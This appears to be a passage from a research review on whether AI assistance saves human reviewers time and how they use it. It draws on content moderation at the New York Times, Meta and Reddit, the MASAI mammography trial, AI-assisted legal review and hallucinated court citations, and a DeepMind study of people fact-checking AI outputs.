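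The extra half minute may have gone into weighing the arguments or just into reading them. Participants also had to write down their reasons, and trained raters found no group's reasons better than those of the other two. If people who saw both sides reasoned more deeply, the deeper reasoning affected which law they chose but not how well they justified the choice. Sekwenz and colleagues compared times only between the two assisted groups, so the result doesn't show that either kind of help was faster than working alone.

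In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) also found that the form of help mattered. They asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, given the opinion of one group of earlier raters. Adding an AI model's direct prediction did not improve their accuracy, which stayed near 50%, but adding short descriptions of relevant cues that the earlier raters had overlooked raised it to 61%. Unlike the prediction, which is a verdict, the cues are closer to evidence. However, the study focused on accuracy, so it can't show whether people given the cues examined the conversations for longer.

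Professional reviewers may also accept many AI findings that are wrong. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes five in-house reviewers who checked AI-made video advertisements with an AI's list of possible faults on screen. They accepted 75% of its findings about how the product looked, although only 46% of such findings had matched labels made earlier by people who had not seen the AI's output. One reviewer had marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the findings were hidden, but marked nearly as many as the others when the findings were visible. The researchers had no independent labels for the advertisements in this round, so they could not tell how much of the agreement was over-reliance and how much came from reviewers noticing real faults they would otherwise have missed.

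## What organisations do with reviewing time that AI saves

The Snapchat moderators could not choose what to do with the second or so they saved per post. At work, the employer usually makes that choice by setting targets and staff numbers. When AI shortens reviews, a manager can assign more reviews or cut staff. Either decision can leave reviewers with no extra time for difficult cases.

### More comment sections at the New York Times

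Until 2017, moderators at the New York Times read every reader comment before the paper published it. According to Digital Trends' *Alphabet is helping The New York Times improve its comments section*, a team of 14 approved about 12,000 comments a day. If all 14 worked eight hours, they had about 34 seconds per approved comment, or less counting the ones they rejected. The paper kept the work manageable by opening only about 10% of its articles to comments.

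In June 2017, the Times launched Moderator, a tool it had developed with Jigsaw, a sister company of Google. A model trained on the moderators' past decisions estimates how likely they are to reject each new comment. The tool displays the comments as dots on a chart, sorted by that estimate, and moderators check a sample from different parts of the chart.

The paper said in advance that it would use the time to open more articles to comments. Bassey Etim, who ran the comments team, told Nieman Lab that moderating nearly every comment by hand "has run its course". CNN (2017) reported that the paper would open about 25% of articles to comments immediately and hoped to reach 80% by the end of the year, without adding staff. Poynter (2017) explained that the remaining 20% would probably stay closed because they included breaking news that invites speculation about who committed a crime.

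*Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) compares 12 randomly chosen months from the three years before September 2016 with the same months four years later, so that both sets fall at the same points in the US presidential cycle. It leaves out the months in which the newspaper was testing the tool. The 24 months contain 79,824 articles, and about 11% of them dealt with one of 11 contentious social issues, such as abortion or gun rights. The study identified these articles using the newspaper's keywords and a check by GPT-4.1 mini.

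| Estimated share of articles open to comments | Before AI | After AI | Increase | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social issues | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 points | 2.7 |
| Other topics | 8.8% | 24.8% | 16.0 points | 3.4 |

These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as an article's length and its page in the print edition. The odds are the share of open articles divided by the share of closed ones. They grew significantly less for social issues, but the increases in the share of open articles differed by only one percentage point. Social-issue articles were already more likely to have comments, so a similar percentage-point increase was a smaller proportional rise.

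The largest increases were in lighter sections, including Crosswords & Games, Real Estate and Movies, while increases in the U.S. and World sections were roughly average. Rajadesingan suggests that comments on social issues still take a lot of work even with AI, because moderators have to check facts and current AI systems handle subjects such as race and gender poorly. If so, the newspaper expanded commenting most in the sections where each extra comment took the least work to moderate.

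### Was this saved time spent on volume?

The announcement is the best evidence that the tool made the expansion possible. The newspaper linked the two before either had taken effect, and it did not plan to hire more moderators.

But Rajadesingan had no data on moderators' hours and no comparable newspaper that went without AI. The newspaper's subscriber numbers grew rapidly over the same years, which may have given it more money for moderation and more reason to offer readers somewhere to talk. The news also changed, with disputes over Supreme Court nominations and immigration enforcement. Any of these could have led editors to open more articles to comments.

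The expansion also seems to have fallen well short of the 80% target. Across both periods, only 24% of the articles in the study had comments, so the later share was probably far below 80%. Perhaps the tool saved less time than hoped, or editors had other reasons to keep articles closed.

Moderators saved some of this time by no longer reading every comment. The tool was designed to replace part of their scrutiny, much as triage would in mammography, so the main question is whether more bad comments got through.

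To assess this, Rajadesingan scored 120,000 published comments on social-issue articles with classifiers that Jigsaw had trained on the Times moderators' decisions. The share that the moderators would probably have rejected barely changed, from 27.3% before AI to 26.9% after. None of the nine measures changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. The share of toxic comments rose by only one percentage point, from 1.9% to 2.9%, but that is an increase of about half.

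This is only weak evidence that scrutiny held up. The data contain no rejected comments, so they can't show whether readers were submitting better or worse comments than before. The classifiers may also be closely related to the model inside Moderator, and would then tend to miss the same bad comments. An independent human audit would be a better test.

### Meta's claim about freed reviewers

In May 2025, Meta said it had begun using large language models to screen out some posts that it was highly confident did not break its rules. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes the company as writing that this "frees up capacity for our reviewers", who could then concentrate on content more likely to break the rules. This sounds like reinvestment of the saved time, but testing the claim would require data on how long reviewers spent on each suspicious post before and after the change.

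NPR had also obtained internal documents about a different kind of review, in which staff assess whether a new feature could violate privacy or harm children. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. In most cases, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, but the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. The saved time would go to developers, who could release features sooner. A former executive warned that "less rigorous scrutiny" would create higher risks.

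### Fewer human reviews

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would rely more on advanced AI and less on the outside companies that supply most of its moderators. People would still design and evaluate the AI systems and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to restore a disabled account on appeal or report a user to law enforcement. Meta employs thousands of contractors to review content and did not say how many it would cut, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

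In June, the Financial Times reported figures that Meta had not included in its announcement. According to heise's summary in *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. For some types of content, AI was due to handle nine in ten by the end of 2026.

The newspaper's informants believed that Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its investments in AI, and that the change would save billions of dollars. Meta denied this and cited internal tests in which language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Some insiders thought the company was moving too fast, with too few measures of performance, and said the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts. Meta also rejected this criticism.

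Even if the reported figures are right, they don't show how much time each remaining review gets. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 posts: 500 easy ones that take 20 seconds each and 500 hard ones that take a minute each. If AI takes over the easy posts, it halves the number of human reviews but removes only a quarter of the reviewing time.

| What the company does with its staff | Time available per hard post |
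|---|---|
| Keeps everyone | 80 s |
| Cuts a quarter | 60 s |
| Cuts half | 40 s |

A company that cuts staff in proportion to the number of reviews would therefore leave its moderators less time for hard cases than before. Meta's 2025 statement implies something like the first row, or the same staff reviewing more suspicious posts. The 2026 plans point to cuts, but it is impossible to tell which row is closest without staff numbers and review times.

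Soon after the March announcement, the four co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, responded in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the possibility that AI could wrongly remove fewer posts, work better in languages that Meta has neglected, and spare reviewers from some of the most disturbing material. But they noted that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they were uneasy about language models deciding what people may say.

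The co-chairs asked Meta to publish its test results, regularly audit the systems' actual performance, and accept independent oversight during the transition. They did not address how much time the remaining moderators should have for each case, but regular audits would help show whether more errors go undetected as people review fewer posts.

### When moderators decide for themselves

Reddit's communities depend on volunteer moderators, who have no employer to raise their targets. *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* (He, Hong and Raghu, 2025) studied 156 communities that introduced bots to do some of the moderating. Afterwards, the volunteers did 20.9% more policing, particularly of rules that require judgement. In larger communities, they also gave users more explanations and suggestions. Volunteers also became more likely to stay on as moderators.

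*Online Platform Policy and User Engagement* (He, 2021), a dissertation that includes an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The bot, AutoModerator, follows rules that moderators write, such as removing links to blacklisted sites. Subreddits adopted it at different times in 2013 and 2014, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. They used a language model to sort the moderators' public comments into policing, explanations, suggestions and casual talk.

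The new policing seems to have involved work that the bot could not do. Qinglai He, the lead researcher, also moderated a subreddit for data visualisation. Its first rule required high quality, which a bot following fixed rules could hardly judge (interview in Becker, 2022, *Man or Machine?*).

This supports the idea that people reinvest saved time when they are free to. But the researchers counted comments, and 20.9% more policing comments could mean that volunteers handled more cases without examining any of them more closely. In the dissertation's analysis, policing rose by 20.2% while moderators' total comments did not change significantly, so the volunteers may have changed the type of work they did more than the amount. Explanations rose by 14.9%, but the evidence for that increase was weaker.

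A subreddit might also adopt a bot just when its moderators are becoming more active for other reasons. The analysis adjusts for the numbers of active moderators and user comments, and the 15 moderators interviewed for the study said their duties had not formally changed, but neither rules this out completely. AutoModerator is also much simpler than a language model and gives no recommendation on the cases it leaves to people, so the study is better evidence about how people use spare time than about how AI advice affects their judgement.

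In *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation*, Khullar, Burnwal and colleagues (2021) asked more directly what paid moderators do with saved time. Gram Vaani, a social enterprise in India, runs forums where people leave voice messages by phone. Its team of about 15 moderators checks around 1,000 recordings a day. They reject unusable ones, note details such as the speaker's location, and write a short summary or full transcript of some of the rest.

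The researchers introduced software that rejected blank recordings, filled in some of the details and drafted transcripts. They estimated from timings of the separate tasks that it saved 54 of the 134 seconds a moderator spent on an average recording, or about 40%. They then dropped the six-hour limit they had set for the timed sessions and let moderators divide their time as they liked. With the software, moderators wrote more full transcripts and left fewer recordings without any transcription. Many said they had previously been too rushed to give useful recordings enough attention.

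That is closer to reinvestment, because the extra work went into the individual recordings. But the software also made full transcripts quicker to write, especially for long recordings, so moderators had a reason to write more of them even if they had no time to spare. The comparison was small, with 167 recordings reviewed with assistance and 255 different ones reviewed without it. A full transcript mainly makes a recording more useful to others, and doesn't prove that anyone checked the recording more carefully against the forum's rules.

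An employer could instead have used the software to save money. Khullar and colleagues calculate that it could cut the cost of moderating a recording by about 17%, after accounting for the cost of speech recognition. The employer would then have needed fewer hours of moderation and might not have produced the additional transcripts.

### One reader instead of two

Swedish breast screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers used AI risk scores to decide which examinations needed both. The software, an earlier version of the Transpara system used at Radboud, scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists still read those that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports a safety analysis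 done after about 80,000 women had joined the trial.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Women recalled | 861 | 817 |
| Cancers detected | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In the trial's interim results, radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings with AI and found 41 more cancers, an increase just short of statistical significance. The increase was significant in the full trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports final detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with 44.2% fewer readings.

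In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers to assess how many cancers the radiologists had missed, which detection rates do not show. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the result rules out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was the same.

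Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of the errors that reviewers miss, because many were not visible on the earlier mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite research in which only 20–30% of them had looked highly suspicious at the previous screening. Even so, this is far better evidence than most organisations have when they reduce human review. The Nottingham readers found fewer of the cancers that AI had missed. The same may have happened here, but not enough to make the new procedure worse overall.

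The extra cancers detected do not show that radiologists reinvested the time they saved. High-risk examinations had two readers in both groups, but in the AI group the readers also had the AI's score and marks, and viewed the marks only after a first look without them. The researchers also told radiologists to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. These changes could explain the higher detection rate even if nobody looked at a mammogram for longer.

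The trial counted readings but did not measure how long they took. AI would have saved no reading time if each reading with it took 1.8 times as long as one without it. That is unlikely, because the Radboud radiologists were only about 5% slower with AI. At the 29.4 seconds they took per reading without AI, the 36,886 avoided readings come to about 300 hours. That is about 19 hours for each of the trial's 16 radiologists over more than 15 months, and it would have been about twice that if every woman had been in the AI group.

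Gommers, one of the trial's researchers, said in a comment quoted by AJMC that radiologists could spend the saved time on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. Patients could benefit from that even though nobody would examine the screening images more closely. The trial did not measure whether any of this happened, and the gain could be hard to notice, given the Norwegian estimate of a low to moderate effect on total workload.

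### When AI speeds up the work before the review

AI can also save time for the people who produce the work, which gives reviewers more to check. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

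The scientists seem to have reinvested the time they saved in more research, but much of that research created a need for more testing. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) says that nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists also reported spending substantial time verifying the AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up tasks such as computation, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do very well.

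Suppose a laboratory comes up with 10 hypotheses a month and can test 8, so its backlog grows by 2 a month. If AI helps it come up with 15 and it can still test only 8, the backlog grows by 7. The scientists have put all their saved time into research, but the share of hypotheses they test has fallen from 80% to 53%. If managers respond by asking for quicker tests, each hypothesis will also get less scrutiny.

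The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, which could be as far off as the developers' estimates in METR's trial. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI tools to scientists. The survey also cannot show whether scientists now test each hypothesis more or less carefully. But a similar shift happened in code review at Meta, where reviewers fell behind after AI helped programmers write longer changes.

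## Legal review with AI recommendations and citations

When a person ignores a lawsuit, the court can rule for the other side without a trial, which is called a default judgment. The court still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements, and with the defendant absent, nobody else is likely to point out a mistake.

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends as many as 30,000 debt-collection requests for default judgment to its staff each year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less money, and in 32%, the company that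 sued should have had to correct its paperwork first.

### A trial with law students

The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a "Default Assistant" for cases brought by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and then sue the borrowers. Case files average about 55 pages. For each legal requirement, the software finds the relevant pages and has GPT-4.1 pick out quotes and tables. It discards any quote it cannot locate in the original file. GPT-4.1 then uses what remains to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation. Reviewers can open each citation to see the passage highlighted on its original page.

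In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the Default Assistant and analysed 204 case reviews from each group. Both groups had the case files and the same checklist of seven requirements. Three trained research assistants had independently labelled each case, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

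With AI, students spent an average of 12.8 fewer seconds on each requirement, a reduction of 25.9%. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 6.0%. Both differences were statistically significant. The time savings work out to a drop from about 49 seconds per requirement to 37. For a case with seven requirements, the total falls from nearly six minutes to a little over four.

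| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Change in time | Reviews with a defect (of 204) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and lawsuit filed in time | 78% | 88%* | −34%* | 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95%* | −30%* | 14 |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92%* | −31%* | 19 |
| Chain of title (every later owner of the debt) | 88% | 93% | −18% | 6 |
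| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | −7% | 0 |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | −30%* | 0 |
| Request for judgment matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | −24%* | 18 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the groups.

### Did the saved time go into harder questions?

If students used the time they saved on searching to think harder, the extra time should be clearest in chain of title, where the reviewer has to follow the debt from one owner to the next and check that the documents support each sale. Worledge and colleagues describe this task as taking substantial additional reasoning, whereas most of the others mainly involve finding a fact in a long file. Students spent 18% less time on chain of title, though the difference was not significant and the true change may be close to zero. No other requirement took longer either.

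The time limit does not explain this. Students with AI submitted the case after a little over four of their ten minutes on average, so most of them could have spent another minute or two on the ownership documents.

This is fairly good evidence that students did not move time from easy requirements to hard ones. It doesn't rule out that they moved time from searching to reasoning within a single requirement, because the website recorded the two together. Suppose a student without AI spends 40 seconds finding the sale documents and 20 seconds comparing them. If AI cuts the search to 20 seconds and she spends 29 seconds comparing, her total time falls by 18% even though she reasons for 45% longer.

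### How accuracy rose without more time

Accuracy improved most on the payment date, the balance and the address, which could be anywhere in the file. A student who can't find the evidence for an address may conclude that the company never supplied it. When the AI shows her the sentence, she only has to check it.

The types of mistakes fit this explanation. The published accuracy and error rates imply that unaided students made about 167 mistakes across all seven requirements, while students with AI made about 91. Of the 76 mistakes that AI prevented, 68 were false alarms, in which a student would have marked a requirement as unsatisfied when it was met. On the debtor's address, for example, false alarms fell from about 25 to 9, while missed defects rose from 6 to 7.

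Students missed about 14 defects with AI, compared with 22 without it. Most of the improvement came from checking whether the request matched the complaint, where students caught 17 of 18 defects with AI and 11 without it. Worledge and colleagues caution that such differences come from one or two cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same case.

The trial therefore provides much stronger evidence that AI stops reviewers from rejecting valid claims than that it helps them find defective ones. Fewer false alarms benefit the companies that sue and save the court from asking for needless corrections. Whether reviewers catch defects matters more to defendants.

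### When the recommendation was wrong

The AI alone was right more often than unaided students on every requirement. Its accuracy figures imply roughly 104 wrong recommendations among the 1,428 in the trial, and students caught most of them. The researchers found only a few cases of over-reliance per requirement, but these occurred across requirements. Students gained more from following correct recommendations than they lost through over-reliance.

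Students also overruled the AI when it was right. If they followed fewer than half of its 104 wrong recommendations, doing so caused at most 52 of their 91 mistakes, and the other 39 or more must have come from rejecting correct recommendations. This suggests that they did not simply copy the AI's answers, but it also means that their independent judgement sometimes made the results worse.

The researchers included citations because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations can increase over-reliance, while explanations that help people check the answer can reduce it. The trial does not test this, since every assisted student saw both recommendations and citations. Experiments with people who rate AI answers have tried showing evidence without a verdict.

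Even an accurate quote can support a wrong recommendation. The complaint may state a payment date that puts the lawsuit within the four-year limit, while an account statement 30 pages later gives an earlier date. A student who checks only the cited sentence will find it where the AI said it was and miss the conflict. To measure how often reviewers miss such conflicts, researchers would need many defective cases in which the AI also missed the defect. This trial can't provide that evidence for chain of title, the requirement that demands the most reasoning, because only six reviews involved a defective chain, of which each group caught three.

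### Ten minutes in the trial, four in court

Court attorneys have far more experience than the students, but less than half the students' maximum time. At the students' pace, four minutes would be enough for about five of the seven requirements without AI and six or seven with it. If attorneys currently skim some requirements because they run out of time, AI could let them examine more of each case, and the average time per case might not fall.

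Attorneys also seem to make different mistakes than the students did. The court had approved all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had major defects. The unaided students caught 8 of 11 major defects, and those with AI caught 9. The students may have done better than the court because they knew researchers were testing them and had more time and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. They also wrongly rejected 18% of the cases without a major defect. Because the court rarely rejects anything, AI can't help it much by preventing wrongful rejections. It would have to help staff find more defects, which is where the trial's evidence is weakest. Worledge and colleagues think AI could improve defect detection more in court than in their trial, because the students were already inclined to reject cases.

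The court could also spend the saved time on new checks. Several of its judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence, which would make each manual review longer. But debt buyers may use AI to file more cases, and faster reviews might then only keep up with the queue. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court, which could show whether staff rely on the recommendations more as they get used to them.

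### Highlights saved time, but summaries did not

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment that separated two kinds of AI help, summaries and highlighting. In early 2022, 206 students from nine US law schools read three legal complaints and answered questions about them. Some students saw the summary, some saw highlighting, some saw both and some saw neither. The AI was a commercial model that Thomson Reuters used to write one-sentence summaries of complaints. The highlighting used darker shading for words that had more influence on the model's summary.

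Students without AI took 1,338 seconds on average, or about 22 minutes. Those with highlighting alone took 941 seconds, 30% less. The summary alone made no significant difference. Students with both were faster than those without AI but slower than those with highlighting alone, though the evidence for the last difference is weak. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly.

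The summary was of so little use because it lacked details that students needed to answer the questions. One summary said that the defendant had wrongfully tried to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff false and misleading information, but a student asked in which state the company had an address for service still had to search the complaint. Highlighting may have shortened that search, but the student still had to read the passage and choose an answer. The Default Assistant finds the passage and proposes the answer, so the reviewer mainly has to check it.

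Nielsen and colleagues doubt that the highlighting worked by pointing to the answers. Students who had it did no better on questions whose answers it marked. But students could take as long as they liked and usually knew when they had found the right passage, so help with finding answers would mostly have made them faster, not more accurate. A better test would compare how long students took on questions with and without highlighted answers.

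The students do not seem to have read selectively. With or without highlighting, they were about as likely to scroll to the end of the complaint, and they wrote equally long explanations of their opinions on the case. In a parallel study by the same team, readers also spent the same proportion of their time on each section of a complaint. This differs from mammography, where radiologists looked at less of the breast with AI. But scrolling past a paragraph is weak evidence of reading it, and a 30% cut in reading time spread evenly over a document means less time on every part.

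The students had little reason to put the time they saved back into the task, because they received $20 however long they took, and more reading would not improve an answer they had already found. Nielsen and colleagues also used only complaints for which two attorneys had judged the AI's summary good enough to publish, 58 out of 100. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when highlighting based on a bad summary draws attention to the wrong words.

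Highlighting can also speed up checking the AI's output. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two legally trained employees reviewed the same model's summaries for correctness. With highlighting, their average time fell from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint. Two people are too few to tell how general that effect is, and the study did not separately measure whether their reviews were as good with highlighting as without it.

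### Faster drafts and better prose

In legal research, lawyers often ask AI to find and write about the relevant law, and then have to review the result. Trials of this work usually time the whole assignment, so they cannot show how much of that time went into checking. They do show whether work finished faster has more or fewer errors.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The AI made them much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a follow-up with two tools from 2024: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal research product that retrieves sources and bases its answers on them.

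The 127 students in that trial completed six assignments, such as analysing a complaint or writing a persuasive letter. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), Vincent AI reduced the time on five of the six by 14% to 37%, and o1-preview by 12% to 28%. Both tools improved the overall quality of four assignments, mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, but o1-preview improved it when students only had to analyse one document they were given.

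Students' finished assignments contained 11 hallucinations, such as made-up cases, with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent AI. According to an earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students without AI produced about as many as those with Vincent AI. These are escaped errors, since students could have checked their work before submitting it. If the assignments were split evenly between the conditions, students used each tool on about 250, so hallucinations were uncommon even with o1-preview. But the students who used o1-preview finished early and still submitted more of these errors than the others. They could probably have removed most of them by spending part of the saved time looking up the cases.

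In a newer trial at the University of Minnesota, Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues tested whether displacement lasts beyond the AI-assisted task. They expected that students who used AI to summarise unfamiliar law would understand it less well afterwards. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, about 100 students had up to 75 minutes to combine five sources into one account of a legal rule, either with Gemini 2.5 Pro or without AI. Everyone then took a closed-book test and had an hour to apply the rule to a client's problem, both without AI.

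The students who had used AI wrote better summaries in less time, and their understanding of the rule did not suffer. They also did better on the client's problem. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* takes this as a sign that early use of AI strengthened their independent reasoning. A simpler explanation is that students could consult their own summaries while they worked on the client's problem, so those who had used AI had better notes. Students could not use their summaries on the closed-book test, where the clearest finding is that AI did no harm.

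In the last task, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their analysis with Gemini. Weaker drafts often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI under artificially tight deadlines or when they are tired. The advice seems sensible, but part of the pattern may be chance. Some drafts score high partly because of luck or a generous grader, and the next version tends to score lower whatever tool the writer uses. Since nobody revised without AI, we can't tell from the trial how much of the decline was due to chance and how much to the AI.

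### Fabricated citations in court

Court filings offer some evidence of what happens outside experiments. If a filed brief cites a case that does not exist, very likely nobody on that side looked up the case, because anyone who did would have discovered the problem. A missed cancer is weaker evidence that nobody checked, because a radiologist can look straight at a cancer and still miss it.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that one such tracker listed 2,203 court matters by October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. If this is the same database, about 940 of its entries date from before 2026, more than the 712 it held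 in December 2025, so part of the growth would come from adding older decisions.

In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 US entries in the database involving people without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers may be using AI, and judges may also have become better at spotting its mistakes. The entries show that hundreds of lawyers have filed work without the most basic check, but they can't show how common unchecked citations are, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fabrications went unnoticed.

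In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir cites, a filing relied on a real authority for a point it does not support. This is weaker evidence that the lawyer failed to check the citation than a made-up case would be. The lawyer may have confirmed only that the case exists, or may have read it and interpreted it too generously, as lawyers also did before AI.

AI makes it easier to cite a case without reading it, because it can supply a citation without showing the decision. A lawyer who searches a legal database usually has the decision on her screen before she cites it. A chatbot gives her the name, the reference and a plausible description, and she has to open the decision separately. If she doesn't, AI has replaced her reading as well as her search. People who represent themselves may not have been able to do that reading in the first place. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in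 *Who Checks the Citations?* that many of them lack access to commercial legal databases and do not know that AI can invent cases.

Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which attorneys said they lacked the time to check carefully. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, one of three attorneys said he had received the brief at the last minute. He still took responsibility for its errors, and the judge fined only the other two. Such explanations are self-serving, but they suggest that faster drafting does not necessarily leave lawyers time to check. Lawyers may have already spent the saved hours on other work, or started late because AI let them.

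*Hallucination-Free?* (2025) tested specialised legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated less than GPT-4, but Demir puts their rate at 17% to 33% of queries. Those were older versions, but in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Who does the checking instead

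Even when AI models fabricate few citations, lawyers have a lot to check. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that were fabricated fell from around 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fabrication at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. The models of late 2026 may do better, but a lawyer can't tell in advance which citations are fabricated. The newer models in the test also cited more cases per document, many of them less well known and harder to verify.

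When the person filing a brief doesn't check it, the opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to. A lawyer who saves an hour by not looking up 20 cases may take part of an hour from each of these readers, and if one of the cases turns out to be fake, the court may also have to hold a sanctions hearing. Other people therefore spend part of the time that AI appears to save in such cases. Some proposed rules aim to return the checking to the filer. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and a proposal in Texas would have signers vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

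AI can also do part of the checking, but it still leaves work for people. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added AI-written case summaries, and had models look for the errors. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84.4% of them. Its overall score implies that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong. For every 100 errors, a reviewer would therefore get 84 correct warnings, about 120 false ones, and no warning about the other 16 errors. In ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors than the test material, an even larger share of the warnings would be false. The model reliably detected nonexistent cases but caught only 53% of wrong page references.

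Demir tested whether AI systems can recognise when none of the available authorities is right. Each system saw a passage from a court opinion and had to choose which of five legal holdings the court had cited, or answer that none of them fitted. When the correct holding was missing, six language models picked a wrong one between 38% and 86% of the time. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so 30% of the time. But it rejected all the options in 26% of the items that contained the correct holding, and in practice a lawyer would then search unnecessarily for another authority.

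When Demir accepted a language model's answer only if a model of the second type agreed, wrong citations fell by half. Disputed answers would go to a person, who could spend her time on those instead of checking every citation equally. Demir did not test whether lawyers would work this way, or whether they would look less closely at answers both models agreed on.

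## People checking AI outputs with help from another AI

The Los Angeles trial could not separate the effect of recommendations from that of citations. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested scalable oversight more directly and separated verdicts from evidence. Raters used one AI's help to check sentences written by another, and the study compared nine kinds of assistance with none. All nine made raters slower, according to the paper's appendix, and raters took longest when they saw only search results. Only one of the nine made them significantly more accurate.

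In this experiment, AI output took these raters extra minutes, so they had no saved time to use elsewhere. For the most part, the extra minutes did not lead to better judgements.

### Nine kinds of help

The test set contained 1,918 sentences that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim might be that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority vote counted as the right answer.

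The assistant was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 valid runs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 60%.

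The assistant was right about 87.7% of all the sentences. To compare the kinds of help, the researchers gave raters only the 611 sentences for which its confidence was 75% or lower. The results below cover the 280 of these for which its confidence was 62% or lower, where people have the most to add. The assistant was right about only 60.5% of those 280.

Each of the ten groups had about 72 crowdworkers, who could all do their own research online. Nine groups also saw some of the assistant's output above the sentence, with a warning that it could be misleading. The output had five parts:

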